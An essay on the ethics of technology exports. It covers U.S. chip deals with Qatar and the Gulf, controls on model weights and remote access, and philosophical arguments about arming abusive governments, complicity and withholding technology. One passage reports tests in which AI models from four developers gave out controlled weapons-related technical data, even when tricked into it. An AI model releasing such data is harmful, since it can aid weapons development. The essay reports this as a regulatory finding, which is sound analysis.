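# The ethics of exporting advanced technology, from weapons and computers to frontier AI

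## What counts as an export, and two ways to judge one

Export controls are laws that forbid people to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or to give them to foreigners, without their government's permission. During the Cold War the Western allies used them to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, and coordinated their restrictions through a committee called COCOM. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military or repressive uses). Since 2022 the United States has applied its export controls to artificial intelligence, first to the specialised chips that supply compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and later to the models themselves. Governments that grant or refuse permission, and companies that ask for it, can judge a transfer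 by what it does for their own country or by what it does to everyone it affects. These two standards often give the same answer, and the ethical dispute is about what to do when they conflict.

### A shipment to Qatar

The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). ("SI", short for Super Intelligence, is the department's current term for AI.) Up to 200,000 of the chips will go to data centres in Qatar run by American companies, and up to 100,000 will go to QAI, a Qatari state-owned company. The Wall Street Journal compared the deal with Washington's 2025 approvals, which let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy up to 35,000 chips each (*Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*, 2026). Before those approvals, Washington had barred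 large sales to the Gulf states because it feared diversion to China. Diversion means passing exported goods, or access to them, to a user or use that the licence did not allow.

The department attached security conditions to the Qatar deal, covering physical and remote access to the chips and checks on who the customers are. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), will monitor compliance. The department mentioned no human rights condition. It justified the deal by its benefits to the United States, citing tens of billions of dollars in chip exports, a trade surplus with Qatar, Qatari investment, and American leadership in the technology.

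The deal also affects people whom those reasons leave out. American chip firms and data-centre operators earn money from it. Qatar's government gets the hardware for an AI industry, and hospitals, universities and businesses there may get better services. But a state that controls 100,000 advanced chips could use some of them to track what its residents write and where they go. BIS, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), named mass surveillance among the abuses that wider access to AI could assist. If a hostile army ends up using the chips, people far from Qatar could be harmed. Advanced chips are also scarce, so buyers elsewhere may wait longer for theirs. Nobody has established that QAI will cause any of these harms, so an official has to estimate how likely they are before the chips leave. How much a wrong estimate matters depends on whether the supplier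 can undo the transfer.

### What a supplier can take back

A seller of chips has very little control over them after delivery. It can refuse the next shipment or withhold support, but the processors already installed keep working. The exporting government can keep legal control over them. Under an American rule of November 2026, a foreign data centre may need new permission if it starts using installed chips for certain customers, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). Such a rule would be harder to enforce against a government on its own soil. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, compared Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 to what a host state might do with data centres if AI becomes as valuable as some forecasters expect.

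A customer can also rent time on the chips over a network, without moving them. The owner can end the rental, but the customer keeps whatever it has computed by then, including a finished model. American regulators long advised that renting out compute was not an export, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology. That reading allowed some Chinese companies to use chips in Malaysia or Thailand that they could not buy. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, traces how the regulators' view changed.

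Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are different again because they are a file. Whoever holds the file can run the model without the developer, remove its restrictions, or study it to build a rival, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains. Nobody can recall the copies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, compare weights with the strong encryption software that the United States tried to control in the 1990s. Programmers copied and shared it at almost no cost, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the restrictions. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, which amounts to transferring it to the whole world, while developers of closed-weight models keep it and sell access.

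A supplier can withdraw online access to a model faster than any other kind of export. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic switched off two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for all users worldwide after a government licensing order. But users keep the answers they have already received, and some of those answers may themselves be exports. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute put plain questions about weapons to models from four leading American developers. Each model, in at least one category, produced information that export law would probably treat as controlled technical data. The testers built nothing from the answers, so their accuracy is unknown. On the article's reading of the law, the company that runs a closed model is the exporter of such an answer even if a user tricked the model into giving it.

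Help from people can also count as an export. The Wassenaar definition of technology covers technical assistance as well as blueprints and data, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. People taught by an engineer keep what they learned after the engineer goes home. Governments also have trouble detecting such transfers, because nothing passes through customs, and may need forensic audits to prove a violation. Woodward and Rogoyski add that experts move to where the pay and machines are best, which can make controls on know-how largely ineffective over time.

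Supplying technology that the exporter can switch off is probably better for preventing abuse, but it also lets the exporter cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues from the importers' side that poorer countries once used foreign technology to build expertise and found their own firms, whereas AI suppliers now offer them leased access and lasting dependence. Satellite navigation gives some idea of how importers respond. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe had been allied with Washington for decades.

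### Licences, deemed exports and dual use

An export licence is a government's permission for one transfer or a class of transfers. Officials use control lists that describe items by technical specification, and an exporter whose product meets a listed specification must apply for a licence. Catch-all controls also cover unlisted software and technology if the customer wants them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Basic scientific research and information already in the public domain are generally exempt. SIPRI distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation and security, from sanctions, which target one state or user to change its behaviour. The two have blurred in some cases.

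Officials judge an application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. This policy can matter as much as the list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department authorised more than 879,000, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. It is unclear how many of those chips left the United States. Nvidia, the largest supplier, said it had stopped shipping the model in question.

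An export need not cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk, American law can treat that as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. Just Security gives an example in which sharing a piece of information with a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, sharing it with a South African in the United States may need one, and the law may forbid sharing it with a Russian in Russia at all. Using nationality as a proxy for risk is convenient for regulators but hard to justify to the South African, who may have no tie to any government's weapons programme.

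Because of dual use, a control list cannot settle the ethics of an export. The same chip can train a model to read X-rays or to pick faces out of a crowd, so its specifications don't reveal how it will be used. SIPRI finds a partial solution for models. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that most fall outside the controls, but their purpose becomes easier to identify as developers select and label training data for a particular task. Chips don't become specialized in this way, so an official who wants to know what 100,000 of them will be used for has to ask about the buyer.

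### Two tests and three positions

An export can be judged by what it does for the exporting country's security, wealth or influence (the national advantage test), or by what it does to everyone affected and the exporter's duties to them (the moral test). Few people rely on only one test, so it helps to separate three positions on how the two fit together.

Some people judge an export only by whether it benefits the exporting country. For them, the Qatar deal depends on whether the revenue and influence outweigh the danger of diversion to China. They would count surveillance of people in Qatar only if it harmed the United States, for example through scandal or a damaged alliance. A security official who thinks AI will soon decide the balance of power could use the same test to refuse the sale. Washington came close to applying the test openly in 2026, when it gave the Emirates much freer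 access to chips after they had fought beside it against Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports an American official's explanation that the Emirates had proved a reliable ally.

Others let national advantage decide within moral limits. An official who takes this view first asks whether the sale would breach a moral limit, for instance by creating a serious risk that QAI's chips would be used for grave abuses. If it would, the official refuses the sale, however much money is at stake. If it wouldn't, the national interest decides. The official might well split the Qatar deal, approving the 200,000 chips for American operators, who can turn a customer away, but demanding more assurance about the 100,000 that a state-owned firm will hold. The decision then depends almost entirely on where the limits are set and how much evidence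 is needed to show that a sale breaches them.

The remaining position makes the moral test decisive and treats advantage as one consideration within it. American jobs and safety count because Americans are among those affected, but so do the interests of the patient in Doha, the dissident, and the researcher elsewhere who gets no chips. An exporter who reasons this way could refuse a profitable sale because it does more harm than good, even if it breaches no fixed limit. The exporter could also have a duty to supply a country with nothing to offer in return. Moral limits on the pursuit of advantage would seldom create such a duty, because they usually only rule out sales. How much this position differs from the others in practice depends on how much extra weight a government may give its own citizens.

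All three positions could approve the Qatar deal as announced, but they would disagree if the facts changed. Suppose that in 2028 a ministry rented capacity from QAI to track critics of the government, and no chip or secret went to China. Someone who considers only American advantage would have no reason to act unless the affair hurt the United States. Someone who holds either of the other two positions would have reasons to stop, but by then most of the chips would be in Qatar.

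### American policy since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, a phrase that CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats as the mandate for the controls that followed. In October the government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In 2023 it tightened the rules and extended them to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operate. Crowell & Moring (2026) report that BIS has since confirmed this requirement is still in force. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers: eighteen close allies with preferential access, arms-embargoed countries with almost none, and everyone else under caps on imported compute. The rule also controlled closed model weights for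 the first time, starting with models trained using 10^26 or more computational operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American firms and the offence to dozens of countries given "second-tier status". The administration then began promoting exports of American chips, data storage and models as a package, partly through an American AI Exports Program, although new restrictions followed in June and November 2026.

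BIS gave reasons of both kinds for the diffusion rule. It cited preserving American leadership and benefits to humanity, and listed human rights abuse beside biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers. The rule applied these reasons crudely. Officials would presume approval for a middle-tier country until its imports reached a set allocation, and then refuse. An elected government outside the eighteen thus faced the same kind of cap as a Gulf monarchy, whatever either meant to do with the chips. Companies with the broadest authorisation could build abroad but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. The rule did not control open weights.

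A month before the rule appeared, the Carnegie Endowment mapped the American debate from dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts. It found three camps, though it admitted the groupings were crude. Advocates of control wanted to keep the most advanced chips and model weights within a small club of allies. They tended to expect sudden, dramatic progress in AI, and some feared that a race among many powers would leave no time for safety testing. Advocates of diffusion wanted American technology in foreign markets before Chinese rivals arrived. They expected slower change, as with electricity, and pointed out that Britain's old export controls on textile machinery had mainly caused British firms to lose customers. Advocates of leverage stood between the two and would trade access for concessions. The Qatar deal, with its large volumes and its security conditions, borrows from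 both diffusion and leverage.

Carnegie's map groups people by strategy, but people who favor the same strategy can have different ethical reasons for it. One advocate of control may want to keep chips from the Gulf because spies could steal American secrets there, another because the police could use the chips against dissidents. Advocates of diffusion include firms that want sales and writers who believe American models spread free speech. Some advocates of leverage would ask a buyer for military bases or votes at the United Nations. Others, including the researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, would ask for incident reporting and secure storage of model weights, to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would affect every country.

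## Philosophical arguments about supplying governments that abuse power

Most of the philosophical writing on whether anyone may supply a government known to abuse its power concerns weapons, and even that is recent. When the political philosopher James Christensen published *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* in 2015, he said that his colleagues had virtually ignored the arms trade. Weapons are a clearer case than chips because people buy them for their capacity to injure. But politicians defend arms sales with arguments that would apply to almost anything an abusive government wants, so it helps to examine those arguments as they apply to weapons first.

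### The right to security

Christensen starts from the premise, which few people reject, that everyone has a right to physical safety, including rights against assault, torture and killing. A state therefore has a duty to protect its citizens. It needs weapons to do so, because armed criminals and hostile states exist and a general agreement to disarm would invite cheating. Some states cannot make adequate weapons and have to buy them, which is possible only if someone is permitted to sell. States that could make their own may also buy abroad if that is more efficient. On this argument, an arms trade is permissible because it helps to keep people safe.

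Christensen argues that the same right limits the trade. Nobody may sell weapons such as nerve gas or landmines, because they kill indiscriminately and so nobody may use them. A state must also avoid depriving foreigners of their safety, and if it arms a government that tortures and kills its own people, it becomes complicit in those abuses. Christensen concludes that states must refuse such sales and stop their companies from making them. He regards this as a duty of justice, so the state may enforce it against a company that disagrees.

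The obvious objection is that a government has duties to its own citizens. After September 2001, the United States sold more weapons to several oppressive governments because they were helping it fight terrorists. Christensen cites an analysis of 25 countries with strategic roles in that campaign. In more than half of them, the State Department itself had reported serious abuses by the government or its security forces. Christensen could have answered the objection by saying that a duty not to harm outweighs a duty to help, but some philosophers reject that distinction, so he uses other arguments.

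He says the seller must show that the sale makes its own citizens safer, since arming a hated regime can also lead more people to join the terrorists who oppose it. Citizens have a right to adequate security, not to the most security possible. Similarly, a wealthy mother in a safe neighbourhood has no duty to hire a guard for her child. The seller must also show that there is no acceptable alternative to the sale. Even if it can show all this, its duty is only to protect people by permissible means. A mother whose child will die without a new heart may not kill someone to get one, even though one person dies either way.

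Christensen's argument depends mostly on the heart example, which is open to challenge. The mother kills the donor herself, whereas an exporter supplies somebody else who may kill. Christensen narrows this difference by describing how weapons help a ruler in ways besides arming the police. They strengthen the state against dissidents and against foreigners who might intervene, and supplying them shows that other countries will cooperate with the state however it behaves. His main example is Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after 2001 while the State Department was describing torture there as systematic. In that case the abuse was routine and the seller knew about it. When a government's abuses are less regular, the exporter's contribution to any killing is less certain and the comparison with the mother is weaker.

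### Oppressive governments with real enemies

People who live under a dictatorship have a right to be safe from foreign armies as well as from their own police. If a murderous neighbour is about to invade, the premises that allow arms sales to a democracy seem to allow sales to the dictatorship too. Christensen says in the 2015 paper that most of his argument also applies to states that attack others. A state under attack is a different case, and he discusses the security interests of oppressive states in another paper, *Arming the Outlaws*.

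His 2015 conditions for supporting rebels against an oppressive regime would suit this case fairly well. The rebels need a just cause and no alternative to war, the harm must be proportionate, and outsiders must have reason to expect that the rebels will not deliberately attack civilians. Applying these conditions to a threatened dictatorship means considering which weapon is supplied. A government can hardly use an anti-aircraft missile against a demonstration, but it can use rifles and tear gas. Even supplying the missile frees money for the police and makes the ruler harder to remove, so it is justified only if invasion is a serious prospect.

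Sometimes there is also a better way to help. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Symposium on The Ethics of Indirect Intervention*, the philosopher Helen Frowe argues that governments can act wrongly even when they assist a justified rebellion, because rebels typically cause some unjust deaths and the governments might have prevented more harm by other means. A supplier worried about the dictatorship's neighbour could send its own air-defence crews and withdraw them when the danger passes.

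### "They could buy CS gas from the US"

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, according to which a sale is permissible if the buyer's victims would have been no better off without it. Defenders of arms sales to apartheid South Africa made the same argument.

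A seller can make the argument about the past ("it made no difference") or about the future ("it is unlikely to make a difference"). Christensen takes the forward-looking version more seriously, because the backward-looking one would excuse an official who approved a sale against all the evidence and got lucky. To rely on the forward-looking version, an official has to know how much the buyer wants and when, whether rivals can deliver that quantity in time, what they charge, and whether the rivals' governments might refuse a licence. Britain has sometimes issued licences with no limit on quantity, including one for crowd-control equipment for Hong Kong in 2015. Under such a licence, the government doesn't know how much it has allowed, so it can hardly know that the sale is harmless. Christensen adds that buyers usually pick a supplier because its goods are better or cheaper, so officials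 should presume that a sale will make a difference until they have evidence that it won't.

Refusing a sale can prevent harm even if a rival will probably step in, because the rival's substitute may be less harmful or arrive later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a surveillance system would enable 100 units of harm, spread evenly over five years. If the exporter refuses, there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will supply a system 70 per cent as harmful. That system would arrive a year late and so run for only four of the five years. The expected harm after a refusal is 0.8 × 0.7 × 4/5 × 100 = 44.8 units, so the sale adds 55.2 units of expected harm.

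More generally, let *p* be the chance that a rival supplies the buyer, *q* how harmful the rival's system is relative to the exporter's, and *t* the share of the five years that the rival's system runs. The sale then adds 100 × (1 − *p* × *q* × *t*) units.

| Chance of a rival | Rival's harmfulness | Delay | Expected harm after refusal | Harm the sale adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 1 year | 44.8 | 55.2 |
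| 50% | 70% | 1 year | 28 | 72 |
| 95% | 95% | 3 months | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 100% | none | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 156.25% | 1 year | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 200% | 1 year | 128 | −28 |

If the rival's system is no more harmful than the exporter's, the sale adds no expected harm only if the rival is certain to supply an equally harmful system without delay. Even with a very close substitute, the sale adds 14 units. The added harm can also fall to zero if the rival's system is much more harmful, and beyond that point refusing to sell increases the expected harm. An exporter in that position has a much better defence than Hammond's, because it can say that the sale protects people. The result also depends on how one counts the delay. If the rival's system would do its harm over five full years whenever it arrived, the delay would not reduce the total harm, and the sale in the first row would add 44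 units instead of 55.2.

An exporter's decision can also change the chance that a rival sells. Christensen points out in his 2015 paper that an exporter who sells can't hope to persuade others to refuse, and can hardly threaten them with economic penalties for selling. If refusal would cut the chance of a rival sale from 80 to 50 per cent, the exporter's sale adds 72 units, as in the second row. Competition among sellers also lowers prices, so the buyer can afford more weapons. Christensen concedes that lower prices have the benefit of reducing what oppressive exporters earn.

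The argument that another supplier would sell anyway becomes stranger when every exporter uses it. If two suppliers offer identical systems and each is sure the other would sell, each concludes that its own sale adds no harm, yet the buyer still gets a system that does 100 units of harm. Julia Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* discusses everyday choices with this structure, such as consumer purchases, where no single choice seems to matter but enough people could prevent a serious harm by choosing differently.

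Now suppose both suppliers are sincere. Each will sell only if its sale makes no difference, and each knows this about the other. If one refuses, the other becomes the only possible supplier, so its sale would make a difference and it refuses too. The first supplier's sale would therefore also have made a difference, so neither can sell. Adding more suppliers of the same kind doesn't change this. The inconsequence argument works only if at least one supplier would sell whatever the harm, and an exporter who relies on the argument should be able to name that supplier.

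### The insult in a sale

In his 2020 paper, Christensen also replies to the inconsequence argument for cases in which the buyer really would get the same weapons anyway. He addresses consequentialists, who are the most likely to accept the argument because they judge acts by their outcomes.

Christensen starts from the fact that nobody can see a seller's intentions directly. If people whom the police have beaten see a foreign government equip those police, they can reasonably conclude that the foreigners care little about them. That conclusion distresses them and lowers their welfare, so a consequentialist has to count it. Christensen calls this an expressed harm. It can occur even if the seller meant no disrespect, because it depends on what the victims reasonably perceive.

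He then argues that offers don't replace one another as sales do. If one country sells a batch of tear gas, another country doesn't sell that batch, so the physical harm from one sale replaces the harm from the other. But several governments can make offers to the same ruler at once, and each offer or invitation adds an insult, whoever makes the eventual sale. Britain, for example, has invited delegations from Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to its arms fair in London.

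A careful exporter might reply that it sells only when the sale makes no difference to what happens. Christensen doubts that the victims would believe this, since the exporter could have refused earlier sales for selfish reasons. He thinks Britain might have convinced them by giving a large share of its tear-gas earnings to Hong Kong's democracy movement. Secret sales would also prevent the insult, but he thinks there are other reasons for openness, such as exposing corruption.

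The argument is sound, but he gives no evidence about how many victims know who supplies their rulers or how much the knowledge hurts them. The insult is presumably a much smaller harm than the torture, and he accepts that a sale's benefits could outweigh the insult. In the invented example, the insult would matter mainly in the fourth and fifth rows of the table, where the physical difference is zero and even a small harm could change the conclusion.

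### Complicity

Many people would condemn the tear-gas sale without calculating its consequences. They would say that Britain was complicit in what the police did. Complicity means sharing responsibility for another's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. Philosophers disagree about whether the contribution has to change the outcome.

Peter Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes the problem that led Kutz to write *Complicity* (2000). We ordinarily assume that people answer only for harms that they made a difference to and could control, yet groups do terrible things while each member can truthfully say that the outcome was beyond their control. Kutz argues that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the participants do together, whatever difference that person made. This argument applies well to an engineer who joins a project to build a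 tracking system for the secret police. It applies less well to a firm that sells standard processors and has no interest in what the buyer does with them, because the firm hasn't joined the buyer's project.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), still tie complicity to causation, but more loosely. They hold that an accomplice makes a secondary contribution, "causal (or potentially causal)", to a wrong that somebody else commits. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, illustrates this with two assassins. The one who kills the target is essential to the murder, and the back-up is "potentially essential" because the first might have missed. Similarly, a supplier's goods may not be indispensable when rivals are eager to sell, but they are potentially essential because the rivals could fail to deliver.

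Lepora and Goodin also treat complicity as a matter of degree. Reagle gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that it was contributing, and knew that the act was wrong. Badness refers to the wrong itself. Contribution depends on how central the help was, how close it came to the harm, and whether the helper could reverse it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so both terms of the formula are zero. An exporter who sells only for money shares no purpose with the torturer, but the first term can still be large, which explains why a profit motive is no defence. These quantities have no units, so the formula cannot rank real companies. Reagle's surveillance examples suggest that a researcher who improves a facial-recognition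 algorithm contributes to later abuses, perhaps blamelessly, while consultants who adapt and install a biometric database for tracking innocent people are full partners in the wrong.

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks that Kutz gave up on causation too quickly. A burglar who uses borrowed tools has received real help from the lender, even if the burglar could have broken in without them. An arms dealer must likewise answer for his own sale, even if it prevents a similar one by a competitor. Preventing the competitor's sale could justify his own only if that was why he made it, and most dealers sell to make money. By Gardner's test, an exporter might be justified in supplying a milder system to keep out a worse one, but not if he wanted the money and merely checked beforehand that the sale was harmless.

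Consequentialists judge a refusal to export by its effects. If the police will have identical gas by the next morning, refusing helps no protester, and other people lose wages for the sake of the exporter's conscience. Jonathan Glover defended this view in 1975, in a paper that Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises. He held that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people are too quick to believe that theirs makes none. He imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager notices any one theft, but the whole village loses its lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one full lunch. By this reasoning, a firm that makes one small part of a large surveillance system could not excuse itself by saying that its part was too small to matter.

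Glover and the complicity theorists would therefore agree about most actual arms sales, because perfect substitutes are rare. They disagree about cases where a perfect substitute exists. Complicity gives an exporter a reason to refuse even then, but perhaps not a decisive one. Lepora and Goodin accept that aid workers may have to supply a warlord to reach starving people, but they insist that the workers are still contributing to a wrong and should admit it.

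### A defence of selling to anyone who can pay

Duncan MacIntosh, in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, defends the weapons industry without denying that its motives look bad. He imagines a platoon pinned down by a sniper. A wounded soldier cries for help, and his comrades die one by one trying to reach him. The others won't leave him, out of friendship, duty or principle. But one of them, a psychopath, wants only to get home, so he shoots the wounded man and the rest escape. MacIntosh argues that some good outcomes depend on somebody who lacks the usual scruples. In his view, societies sometimes need weapons, and an industry that makes them for profit spares everyone else the moral burden.

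He then argues that the industry should sell to whoever can afford its products. He imagines two small countries that have fought for so long that nobody can say who is in the right. If one can buy better weapons, it wins and the killing stops. He expects the richer side to be the better one on average, because societies with rights, the rule of law and little corruption attract people and prosper. He thinks wealth is a more reliable guide than an armourer's moral opinions, which religion, tribe and self-interest are likely to distort.

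MacIntosh considers the objection that a vicious regime could get rich by luck, for example by striking oil. He replies that people seldom agree about who is vicious, that a country which thrives by luck is still thriving, and that evil regimes lose allies until richer coalitions eventually defeat them. He admits that he doesn't know how to define "eventually". As a fallback, he suggests that armourers may ignore morality when neither side has the better cause but should refuse buyers who are clearly evil.

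MacIntosh's argument works best for wars between states. A government that abuses its own people isn't bidding against them, because it buys weapons with their taxes. Selling to the highest bidder will nearly always favour the police over the dissidents, and a richer coalition may not come to help. For such buyers, his fallback gives the same answer as Christensen's argument. MacIntosh is more persuasive about the bias in moral judgments. Washington gave the Emirates freer access to chips after they had fought on its side, which suggests that an official could easily mistake a useful government for a decent one.

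### How far the arguments reach AI

Some AI exports are already close to weapons. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) contends that the United States, by supplying Israel with AI systems as well as arms and money, has raised the question of whether it is complicit in what the paper calls genocide. One can dispute the charge, but it has the same form as a charge about supplying bombs. The arguments about arms apply with little change to targeting systems and tools built to track dissidents.

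General-purpose chips and models are harder to judge than weapons. Christensen distinguishes weapons, which people buy to affect others, from things like a pizza or a novel, which people buy for their effect on themselves. Dual-use chips can serve either purpose, so an official has less reason to presume that selling them will injure innocent people, and a dissident has less reason to take the sale as an insult. But a peaceful stated purpose is also less reassuring, because the buyer can change the use without buying anything new. An oppressive government's real security needs are also hard to separate from its other aims. It might want a model to find security holes in its own networks, but it could use the same model to find them in a newspaper's networks.

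Ordinary people can gain much more from AI than from a shipment of rifles, for example through better medicine or schooling. These benefits belong in the calculation, but a rival might provide some of them if the exporter refused. Suppose the system in the invented example also brought the public 150 units of benefit, and the rival's version were 70 per cent as useful. Refusal would leave an expected 67.2 units, so the sale would add 82.8. An exporter that discounts the harm because somebody else would supply the buyer cannot then count all 150 units of benefit. Weighing the total benefit against the total harm still assumes that gains to patients can make up for harm to prisoners. Christensen's example of the mother and the heart suggests that for the gravest harms they cannot.

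The biggest difference from weapons is that many AI suppliers stay involved after the sale. Christensen points out that a government can't recall rifles it has given to rebels who start killing civilians, whereas it could recall jets it had sent to support them. He doesn't claim that jets are better overall, since bombing also carries a high risk of killing civilians. He imagines future weapons that the supplier could destroy remotely, and MacIntosh similarly suggests weapons that the maker can switch off or that rust after five years. A company that sells online access to a model can already shut that access off. As *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes, the developer chose every feature that a user deals with, maintains it, and may revise it.

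The invented example shows roughly how much this power could reduce harm. Suppose the exporter provides the surveillance system as an online service and cuts it off after one year of abuse, which has done 20 units of harm. The buyer then turns to the rival, again with an 80 per cent chance of success and a year's delay, for a system 70 per cent as harmful. That system would run for the last three years and add an expected 33.6 units. The total is 53.6, only 8.8 more than if the exporter had refused at the start. But if the exporter has only an even chance of noticing the abuse and acting, the expected total rises to 76.8, which is 32 more than if it had refused. The harm from selling therefore depends heavily on how well the supplier can see what the customer is doing. A chip maker sees very little after delivery, and a developer who has published a model's weights may see nothing. A company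 that runs the model itself can inspect the requests, but it may then be reading the private messages of the people it hopes to protect.

An ongoing service also changes the supplier's responsibility. On Lepora and Goodin's account, reversible help counts for less, so a company is less complicit in starting a service that it can stop. But each further month of service is a new contribution. A missile maker who learns of a massacre afterwards can only regret the sale, whereas a cloud provider who learns of mass arrests and keeps the service running is now helping knowingly. The provider can't protect itself by refusing to look, since Reagle notes that an accomplice may be someone who should have known. In Qatar, the American data-centre operators would have to decide every month whether to continue, while whoever licenses the chips for the state-owned QAI has to make most of that decision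 before the chips ship.

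## Philosophical arguments about withholding useful technology

In the 1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer, and the Reagan administration argued about the request for years. The Pentagon objected that India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray, which Indian scientists used for weather forecasting. A refusal might have slowed a weapons programme, but it would also have left farmers with worse forecasts. Losses of that kind are largely missing from arguments about arming abusive governments.

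*Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on American controls over AI, recalls the Indian case. The title refers to a dominant country's unilateral restrictions on other countries' access to chips, models and cloud services. The essay argues that AI tends towards natural monopoly, because a frontier model is very expensive to build but costs almost nothing to serve to one more user. People whom the leading supplier turns away may then have no other supplier. This reverses the inconsequence argument, since a refusal harms the buyer more when there are fewer rival suppliers. The essay predicts more competition among smaller models than at the frontier, so refusals should do the most harm at the frontier.

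The essay bases its moral case on theories by three philosophers, Aaron James, Laura Valentini and Charles Beitz. These theories were developed for trade and the world economy in general, and they don't always support the conclusions the essay draws from them.

### Fair gains from trade

James (2013), in *Fairness in Practice*, treats international trade as a shared practice that countries maintain to raise their incomes, and holds that participants owe one another a fair division of what it produces. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his principles. Trade must leave nobody worse off than they would be in a closed economy. Trading countries should divide the gains equally, though urgent need can justify a larger share for a poorer country. Each country should then divide its share equally among its citizens, unless there is a special reason not to.

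Suppose a rich country would earn 100 units without trade and a poor country 20. Trade raises their incomes to 130 and 30, a total gain of 40 units, of which the rich country gets 30. Dividing the gain equally would leave the rich country with 120 and the poor country with 40. James doesn't ask the rich country to share the 100 units it could have earned alone.

The Cairo Review applies this reasoning to chips by comparing export controls to patent rules. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to protect intellectual property, and defenders say the rules keep the playing field level because no firm can use ideas that a competitor paid for. James replies that the field is level only if the gains are divided fairly, and that developing countries need free use of some patented ideas to get their fair share. The essay concludes that export controls make the field uneven in the same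 way.

The comparison works only in part. Relaxing a patent lets people in poorer countries copy an idea without anyone handing anything over, while lifting an export control only lets companies sell to buyers who can pay. James's principles also apply to the structure of trade over time and give no country a claim to any particular product. A single refused licence therefore does not breach them, and a government could in theory compensate for withheld chips with better terms on something else. A permanent system of caps like the diffusion rule's middle tier is easier to criticise on his view, because it would hold back many countries for years. His account implies duties not to obstruct poorer countries' use of ideas and to trade on terms that share the gains.

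Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, doubt that a closed economy can serve as the benchmark for dividing those gains. Advanced chips illustrate the problem. American firms design them, and a Taiwanese firm makes most of them with Dutch machines. Without trade, the United States wouldn't have these chips either, so nearly all their value would count as a gain to be shared. Other countries would then have an enormous claim, based on a guess about what the world would be like without trade.

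### Is declining to sell coercion?

According to the Cairo Review, it is wrong to restrict others' freedom, even by inaction, and export controls restrict freedom. The theory it draws on, from Laura Valentini's *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, is more cautious. It starts from the liberal idea that anyone who coerces others owes them a justification. Valentini extends the usual notion of coercion beyond threats to any case where one agent foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on another's freedom, compared with the freedom the other would have had without the intervention.

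Coercion in this sense can be just. A chief executive who dismisses half the staff coerces them, but may be justified if the company would otherwise go bankrupt and everyone would lose their jobs. Valentini deliberately leaves justice out of the comparison, because otherwise a rightly imprisoned criminal would not count as coerced.

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi orders chips to run a diagnostic model. If the manufacturer declines, the hospital is no worse off than if the manufacturer had done nothing, so by this definition nobody has coerced it. If the manufacturer wants to sell but its government forbids the sale, the government has removed an option that the hospital would otherwise have had. That is coercion, provided the loss is serious, and officials owe the hospital a justification even though it is foreign. The case is harder if an online provider cuts the hospital off after its doctors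 have reorganised their work around the service. The hospital may be no worse off than if the provider had never existed, but it is worse off than if the provider had not cut it off. The second comparison seems right, because the hospital probably gave up alternatives while it relied on the service.

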